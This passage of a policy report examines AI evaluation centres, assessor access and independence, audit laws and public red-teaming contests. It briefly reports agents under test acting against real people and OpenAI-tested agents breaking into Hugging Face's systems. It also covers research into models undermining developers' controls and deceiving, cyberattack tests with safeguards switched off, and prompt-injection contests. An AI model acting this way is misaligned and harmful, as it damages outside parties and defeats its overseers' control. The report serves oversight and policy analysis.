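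If CAISI had stopped when the flaws looked harmless, its report on the product would have been too favourable. A centre therefore needs time to follow up its early findings. It also needs access to the whole application, not just the model. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the system, but the flaws they found were in a version that people were already using.

The 50% is the success rate of a specialist attack under certain conditions, and does not mean that half of the agent's users were in danger. The account also comes from OpenAI, which benefits if readers conclude that the system of testing and repair works. The same is true of GDS and its report on its jailbreak attempts.

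Evaluation centres can publish much faster when their findings don't reveal a vulnerability that needs fixing. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, and UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. They covered what the model could do, so UK AISI did not have to wait for a developer to fix anything first.

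### How much everyday accuracy the centres test

People who follow this field often assume that centres with early access study misuse and security and leave everyday accuracy to others. UK AISI's own list of publications offers a rough check. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* carried 41 posts from February to October 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, at least a dozen dealt with cyberattacks or defence against them. Four reported research on ordinary use:

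- a pilot study, with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks
- a study showing that the way users phrase a message affects a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear
- a test, in five languages and in both text and speech, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when someone asks
- an analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents, to find out what people use agents for

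In September 2025 it also published a large study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. That study and the research on sycophancy both concern whether a chatbot's answers can be trusted. A sycophantic chatbot, for example, might give a more agreeable and less accurate answer to someone who asks "There's no tax if I give my house to my sister, is there?" than to someone who asks the question neutrally.

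UK AISI does not ignore everyday answers, but most of its effort seems to go elsewhere. None of the four posts offers an ongoing measure of how often a named product answers ordinary questions correctly. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says the results in the institute's trends report come from controlled tests, not real-world use.

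The American centre has come closer to testing everyday answers in one area, since it used to publish findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A model that repeats a government's line on a historical event gives its users an unreliable answer, whether or not anyone is attacking the model. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that the centre no longer published such findings (Khanna, 2026). NIST also lists an agreement under which the centre helps evaluate AI that federal agencies may buy. Buyers tend to care whether a product does its job, so this work could eventually produce evidence about ordinary usefulness.

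NIST tests everyday applications, including ones involving meal plans and sitcoms, through ARIA, a programme separate from the centre. In the United States, then, security and ordinary use are largely tested by different teams within the same institute.

A decent argument for this specialisation is that a test for help with biological weapons needs experts with security clearance and, ideally, a model without its safeguards. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued in IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that the centres and the agencies they work with have national security expertise that companies lack. By contrast, LITRG needed only a phone and a good knowledge of tax to find the error about the sister's house.

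However, small charities cannot check everything, and the work is getting harder as people hand whole tasks to agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A check of the final booking may find the right flight but miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. An assessor would need the record of every step, which the developer or operator usually holds.

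### Measurement institutes and centres elsewhere

National measurement institutes specialise in metrology, the science of measurement. They have traditionally maintained units such as the metre and the kilogram so that measurements made in different laboratories agree. The British and Canadian chatbot figures show that AI testing would benefit from some of the same rigour.

On 29 January 2026 the British government announced a Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). It is part of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, a government scheme to encourage better ways of checking AI systems. NPL intends the centre to do research, offer expertise to companies and researchers, and help them pilot tools for testing AI. NPL's chief executive, Peter Thompson, said that the laboratory would also validate such tools and that the centre would become an independent national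 resource.

Validating AI judges would be valuable because so many tests, like the Open Data Institute's, now rely on them. A measurement institute could work out how often an AI judge agrees with trained people, on which topics it errs, and how much uncertainty it adds to the final score. Assessors could then correct for its errors or choose a better judge.

NPL did not promise to rate individual products, so a council choosing a chatbot should not expect a score from it. NPL wants trustworthy testing tools to reach the market faster, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expects the centre to speed up AI adoption. These commercial aims are compatible with good measurement as long as the centre is willing to report that a popular tool doesn't work.

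Centres in several other countries take a broader view of what to test. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs opened an AI evaluation centre in December 2023, and its criteria include accuracy, reliability and fairness. France's national institute for AI evaluation, launched in 2025, includes LNE, the state measurement and testing laboratory, which was testing language software well before ChatGPT appeared. Japan's AI Safety Institute covers misinformation, fairness and robustness in its guide to evaluation. Prospective users of a product still have to find out whether anyone has tested it against these criteria, though. An international network of these bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice.

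The table matches some questions that people might ask with the public body best placed to answer them.

| Question | Where to look | What will probably be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Could this model help someone carry out a cyberattack? | UK AISI, or CAISSI when it publishes | How far the public version, with its safeguards, would help |
| Do this product's safeguards withstand expert attack? | UK AISI or CAISSI, and the developer's own reports | Findings that the centre shared only with the company or with security agencies |
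| Does an application serve ordinary users and keep to its rules? | NIST's ARIA programme, for its methods | A pass mark, or a verdict on a product now on sale |
| Can I trust the tool that produced this score? | NPL's Centre for AI Measurement, as its work develops | A ranking of the products that the tool has scored |
| How often is this government chatbot wrong about tax? | The department that runs it, and consumer bodies such as LITRG and Which? | A large test by someone with no stake in the answer |

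### Zero Energy, a result published with its limits

In December 2026 UK AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cyberattack test so far. The test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which assessors can watch an attack without harming anyone. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's defences. Unlike UK AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planned route for the attacker to discover.

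According to The Jakarta Post, UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
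| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which notes that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in several news reports was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and its typical run took about three times as long.

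Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence, but it doesn't mean the model would never fail. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). All the runs also used the same network, so they show how consistent the model is there, not how it would do on other networks.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* summarises the long list of limitations of the test that UK AISI published with its results. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human defenders and no AI responding to incidents. One standard security feature was off for technical reasons. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, although most organisations now rely on them. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access to internal systems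 than UK AISI had intended.

UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper might have improved them. That is fair for the task the models faced, but the set-up mistake meant that neither model had to break in from outside, so the test cannot show whether they would have managed it. UK AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and run separate tests starting from outside and inside it.

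Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help. That judgement goes beyond what Zero Energy measured, because it depends on what the NCSC knows about the state of those networks. A government centre can supply such knowledge more easily than an outside laboratory.

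UK AISI has been similarly open about at least one failure of its own. In August 2026 it disclosed an incident in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations. However, it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders can judge the limits of the published work, but they cannot tell whether the unpublished results would change the overall conclusions.

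### The dispute over who tests American models first

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so UK AISI's early access depends on foreign companies and, as events in 2026 showed, on those companies' government.

In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Microsoft also made an agreement with UK AISI that included research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the details of CAISI's three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal made the agreements harder for outsiders to examine, though it did not necessarily end them.

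In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But Bloomberg's report, published in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, called the request a change of policy.

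If a model can find serious flaws in government computers, the US government has good reason to want the first look, and a delay of a few weeks would do the British little harm. An open-ended delay would be more serious, because UK AISI could then publish nothing until after a model's release, when people would already be relying on it.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI and every other organisation outside the United States. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the most capable models.

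In October Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was only partly reassuring, because the White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and he did not name all the models. The Indian Express quoted him as cautioning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

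The Zero Energy results are better evidence that access had resumed, at least for OpenAI's models, because by December UK AISI had run GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which an outsider could not do with the public version. The results do not show whether the Americans tested GPT-6.2 Astra first, or whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

### The American centre's silence and its ties to the White House

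The American centre had no settled leadership for much of 2026. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Administration officials argued that the findings could expose sensitive information, according to Catenaa's *White House restricts public AI safety reports amid security concerns*. Critics replied that public reports help hold developers to account in a voluntary scheme. Both points have some force, but the security argument supports leaving out details of attacks more than withholding whole reports. In Zero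 Energy, UK AISI published success rates, costs and a long list of limits.

Some assessments did appear. NIST lists one of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In July, UK AISI published a joint assessment with the American centre of another open-weight model, Kimi K3. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest item in the American centre's published news.

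Objections came from both parties. In a June letter to two White House officials, *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd argued that the centre's published research strengthens American companies that build models and tests. Khanna followed in August with his questions about leadership and Chinese censorship. By early September the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for details of how the government tests advanced models. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports the group's concern that the testing framework could hide manipulation and corruption. The lack of published detail makes this allegation hard for anyone outside government to rule out.

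In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

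Supporters of closer ties expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money, which it needs. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems, which is plausible because the centre works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments as well as the intelligence agencies. A finding that a model can attack government systems is also of little use if it takes weeks to reach someone who can order repairs.

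The British example supports their case, because UK AISI has published despite its closeness to government. It is part of a ministry and works with the security agencies, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI. But it has had its own trouble with accountability. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that MPs had waited almost two months for a reply to their request for a meeting.

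Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the American centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Political interference could also damage NIST's reputation. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, bases its request for money on NIST's century of trusted and impartial work on technical standards. Developers and foreign governments have less reason to accept a measurement if they suspect that the president's staff approved the result.

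The timing gives the critics some support. The centre published regularly before White House officials reportedly began helping to manage it, and stopped within a few months. This does not prove that their involvement caused the halt, and the centre was also losing directors at the time. But the British comparison suggests that an evaluation centre can be close to political leaders as long as its scientists can publish results that ministers dislike. A US commitment to let the centre's scientists do the same would answer much of the criticism, regardless of where the officials work.

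The administration has given companies a larger part in checking themselves. In September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and in early December they met his Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee that will judge their compliance with the accord to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, had already asked what role government testing would play if companies hire their own evaluators. Because companies can limit what those evaluators see or dismiss them, a public centre has a clear purpose if it has access to the models, the staff and permission to publish.

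## Access, independence and legal protection for assessors

Assessors who want more access than the public has must negotiate for it. LITRG needed no permission to ask GOV.UK Chat about the gift of a house, or to publish the wrong answer it gave, but UK AISI needed OpenAI's agreement to run GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. Before testing starts, assessors need to know which version they will test and for how long, which records and staff they can consult, and who controls the questions and the conclusions. They also need to know what they may publish and when, and whether the company could close their accounts or sue them. It is wise to get these terms in writing early, because a company has most reason to dispute them once it has seen a bad result.

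Deep access to an AI system nearly always comes from the company being assessed, so assessors with the most access also tend to be more dependent on that company than other assessors are.

### What each level of access can support

The table ranks the levels from easiest to hardest to obtain. The weights in the last row are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its outputs.

| Level of access | What an assessor can claim | What remains unknown |
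|---|---|---|
| Public product | The product gave these answers to these questions on these dates | How often real users get wrong answers, and what the model could do without its filters |
| Programming interface (API), through which software can send questions automatically | How often a named version of the model fails on a large set of questions, and how consistent it is | How a product built on the model behaves with its own instructions, search and filters |
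| Version without filters | What the model can do once someone gets past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Internal documents and logs | How often failures occurred in real use, and whether the developer followed its own procedures | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Model weights | How the model arrives at an output, and how its behaviour changes when someone alters it | How a company runs the model, and how its users fare |

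If an assessor sends a public chatbot 500 requests for help with a cyberattack and it refuses them all, the assessor can report that the product refused, but not that the model was incapable of helping, because a filter may have stopped every request before it reached the model. If the assessor then sends the same requests to a version without filters and gets useful help with 400 of them, the product's safety depends largely on its filters, and the next step is to test how easily an attacker could get past them.

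Public access is just as limited for measuring everyday accuracy. An assessor needs the usage logs or a representative sample of real questions to work out what share of users get a wrong answer.

Assessors who get a higher level of access still need the levels below it. The weights of the model behind GOV.UK Chat, for example, would not show them how the search and filters around the model work.

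The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a similar range of access, but ranks documents lowest, as "minimal" access, and the system's inner workings highest. How much documents reveal depends largely on who selects them. A summary that a company prepares for outsiders deserves the low rank, but internal records may contain things the company would have left out of it.

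Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models act against their developers' intentions, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest here, since it wants the access it recommends. But its argument seems right to the extent that a test just before release reveals little about what a model did inside the company months earlier.

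### Who controls the assessment

Practical questions, such as who pays, are a better guide to an assessor's independence than its description of itself. LITRG tested GOV.UK Chat on its own account, whereas Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Support can also come in kind. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, investigated the Hugging Face attack with about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, a figure from *California is deciding who may verify AI*, published by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Financial auditors take fees from the companies they audit, so payment alone shouldn't disqualify an assessor. It matters more whether the fee depends on the result and whether the assessor could afford to lose the client.

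Readers should also ask who chose the tests. In a pilot at OpenAI, Apollo is allowed to examine only agreed claims, models and periods. METR can set its own priorities in its OpenAI assessment, but only within one large training run. These limits may be sensible, but an assessor who finds no problems within them has not ruled out problems elsewhere. The assessment report should therefore say what the assessor asked to test but could not.

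Assessors' independence also depends on who may edit or delay their reports. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. Delay can do as much harm as editing, since a finding about a model is of little use to the public once a newer model has replaced it.

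When access is voluntary, the company can usually withdraw it, and sometimes a government can interfere too, as UK AISI found in its dispute with Washington. Short contracts create a milder version of this problem, because an assessor who hopes for another pilot after a six-week one has some reason to soften its criticism.

An assessor's other business can also affect its independence. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide also mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that those working inside a company should have no other significant business with it. Accenture would not meet that standard. Another assessor at OpenAI, Goodfire, makes software for studying the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI had considered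 buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but Mowshowitz still thinks its work looks a lot like a contract job for OpenAI.

### Protection for testers without an invitation

AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what red teamers try to do. Misuse-detection software can't easily distinguish researchers from attackers, so a company may close a researcher's account. The researcher then loses the access needed to repeat the test and may also lose the record of it. Around the end of 2023, the image-generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that its tool could reproduce film stills almost exactly. When he opened a new account and reported more results, it banned him again.

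A company could also sue a tester for breach of contract, or complain to the police under laws against unauthorised access to computers. Such cases against good-faith AI testers seem to be rare, but the possibility may put off a small charity or a university's lawyers. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. That policy covers the search for security flaws, so it might not protect someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse answers to some groups of people than to others.

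A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise testers who follow stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for two such promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close researchers' accounts, and it would either let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vet the researchers or offer them a fair appeal. The outside body matters because a company that decides who acted in good faith could deny protection to anyone whose findings it disliked.

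The most detailed commitment is European. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused. For models that pose the most serious risks, the code's chapter on safety and security commits companies to give some outside evaluators free access after release. This includes the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed. The companies also promise no legal or technical retaliation for testing or publishing, on condition that evaluators:

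- do not deliberately disrupt the service
- do not deliberately misuse confidential user data
- do not use their access to endanger the public
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, which normally cannot hold up publication for more than 30 business days.

Companies still choose the evaluators, although they must publish their criteria. The code therefore helps an established laboratory more than a member of the public who finds a fault by chance. Developers have a fair reason to be selective, because an unconditional promise would let any attacker claim to be a researcher.

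A safe harbour also binds only the organisation that offers it. A promise by Anthropic not to penalise red teamers would not permit them to attack GOV.UK Chat, which belongs to GDS. Someone testing an application may need permission from both its operator and the maker of the model.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators at his company "employee-like access".

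Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team this kind of access. Under the terms reported by Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

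So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and assessors in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

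OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research is to send six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The non-profit Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Goodfire is to analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

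Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

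The rule on publishing what employees say is stricter still. Apollo may publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some check is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, but here the company under assessment does the checking. Apollo won the right to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and to explain how that weakens its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers of Apollo's two planned reports may therefore see a conclusion without the evidence behind it, but they should at least know that evidence is missing.

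Developers give several reasons for limiting assessors' access. Anthropic says that some information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security and intellectual property. The case for protecting customer data and security details is strong. Withholding trade secrets is harder to justify, because the information a company values most can also be what an assessor needs to judge a risk. Restricting assessors to an approved list of employees is the least convincing limit, because a company can protect its secrets with a confidentiality agreement and still let assessors talk to anyone who contacts them.

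METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better than Apollo's at OpenAI on employee contact and publication rights. OpenAI has more assessors at work, each with a narrower task. Its first assessments focus on how models behave during training and inside the company, so they won't measure how often ChatGPT gives users a wrong answer about tax.

### Voluntary pledges and legal duties

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised President Trump that they would hire outside auditors, under an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of its commitment. The accord is voluntary, so each company can decide how much access it must give auditors to comply.

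The European Union has the most extensive legal powers to assess AI models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, such as those behind popular chatbots, when the documents it has requested are not enough to establish whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate serious risks from the most powerful models. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main advantage over the American arrangements is that the developer does not choose the assessor. But the Commission has no duty to publish accuracy ratings for chatbots.

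Illinois is the first American state to require regular outside audits. Its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, after the lower house passed it by 110 votes to none. The Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

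Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify its redactions, as far as secrecy allows. METR's voluntary agreement with Anthropic goes further than the law on this point, because METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, which is better for readers.

The audit is also limited to compliance with one section of the law, on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). Each company writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks and sets its own risk thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, uncontrolled AI conduct or loss of control. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant even if its chatbot gave thousands of people wrong information about their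 taxes.

The Illinois penalties are modest. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* gives maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The Illinois rules on fees also don't prevent a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, focuses on the assessors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These bodies may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result, and the company they assess must not manage them or control their conclusions. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one, but it does offer an incentive. A court hearing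 a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider an audit to the recognised standards, though the audit won't settle the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct "covered" audits from that date. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report misconduct. SB 813 defines covered audits as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a charity that tests a chatbot on its own initiative is probably unaffected. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements. Neither California nor New York yet requires audits of these developers (Cooley, 2026).

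| Arrangement | Status at the end of 2026 | Must developers take part? | Who chooses the assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, when the Commission demands it | The Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | Yes, if they are large enough | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 | No | The developer |
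| California AB 1405 | Signed; registry due by January 2029 | No, but auditors must register | Whoever commissions the audit |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No | The developer |
| Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Announced in October and November 2026 | No | The developer |

Illinois could accept compliance with a federal scheme in place of its own law, but only if the scheme requires independent audits that are at least as strict as its own or substantially equivalent. The White House accord would be unlikely to qualify because it imposes no requirements.

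None of these measures gives LITRG's American counterparts a safe harbour. The Illinois law protects whistle-blowing employees and gives the hired auditor a right to information, but it gives people who test a product from outside no new protection or right to information.

### Britain's plan for a profession of assessors

Rights of access are of limited use without people who know what to look for. The UK government's roadmap counts more than 524 companies in Britain that check AI systems or sell tools for doing so, and estimates that they contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party assessors are a relatively small part of this market. Customers have little way of telling good assessors from bad ones, because existing certificates vary in unknown ways and none comes from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy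 Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

The government considered certifying people or their methods, or accrediting whole firms, and chose to start by certifying people. Its reasons are persuasive. Certifying a method would suggest that experts agree on it when they often don't, and could keep a practice from changing when it needs to. Certifying methods is also slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, certification under one widely used scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms gave up because of the cost.

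Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that AI auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. They also need specialist knowledge of the sector that uses it. For example, a machine-learning expert who knew nothing about capital gains tax might have missed the error about the sister's house.

According to the roadmap, assessors have difficulty getting information from companies. Companies may hold it back to protect commercial secrets, because they have other priorities, or because they don't realise that their systems pose risks. Some fear that sharing too much would expose them to a security breach. Others have never kept proper records. One technical remedy is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment for running tests, which UK AISI has piloted with Anthropic and the non-profit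 OpenMined. The government also wants guidelines on what information each kind of assessment requires, so that assessors don't have to argue for every document.

In June 2026 the UK government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which has an initial term of one year to work on a code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium and that the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it. The members include UKAS, NPL, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI.

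The code of ethics will be voluntary. BCS also lists an industry advisory group, led by the trade association techUK, which wants the work on ethics and information access to reflect how industry operates today. Companies know which records they hold, so their advice should be useful, but assessors will also ask some of them for those records. The government says in its roadmap only that it will explore ways to put the guidelines into practice in future. Until it does, a British company can refuse to show an assessor its logs without breaking the consortium's rules.

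## Running a public red-teaming contest

In a public red-teaming contest, the systems' owners agree to the attacks in advance, so volunteers avoid the legal worries of testing without permission. The organiser decides whom to recruit, which systems to expose, what instructions to give, how long to run the contest, what counts as a success and what to reward. These decisions affect which failures volunteers find and how many, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing what the organiser decided.

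The DEF CON contest of August 2023 made the format widely known. About 2,200 conference visitors attacked eight language models in 50-minute turns. Public bodies then began to back their own contests. In the autumn of 2024, NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an online qualifier that used the three ARIA scenarios. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, describe the qualifier in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, along with the event that followed at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security.

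In spring 2025, UK AISI sponsored a much larger contest with the AI security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the results. The targets were AI agents with simulated tools, so they could appear to make purchases or open medical records without affecting anyone. Gray Swan held a similar contest in late 2025, and CAISI helped analyse the data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that all 13 models failed at least once.

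| Contest | Red teamers | Systems | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA qualifier, September–October 2024 | 457 enrolled | 3 models | Several weeks, online | The top scorers could go on to CAMLIS |
| CAMLIS event, October 2024 | 30 to 40, depending on the source | Systems from 4 owners | About two days, in person | 139 reported ways to make the systems fail, in an unpublished report |
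| UK AISI and Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 models | 30 days, online | Over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts |
| Gray Swan, with analysis by CAISI, late 2025 | 464 | 13 models | Three weeks, online | 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts |

### Whom to recruit

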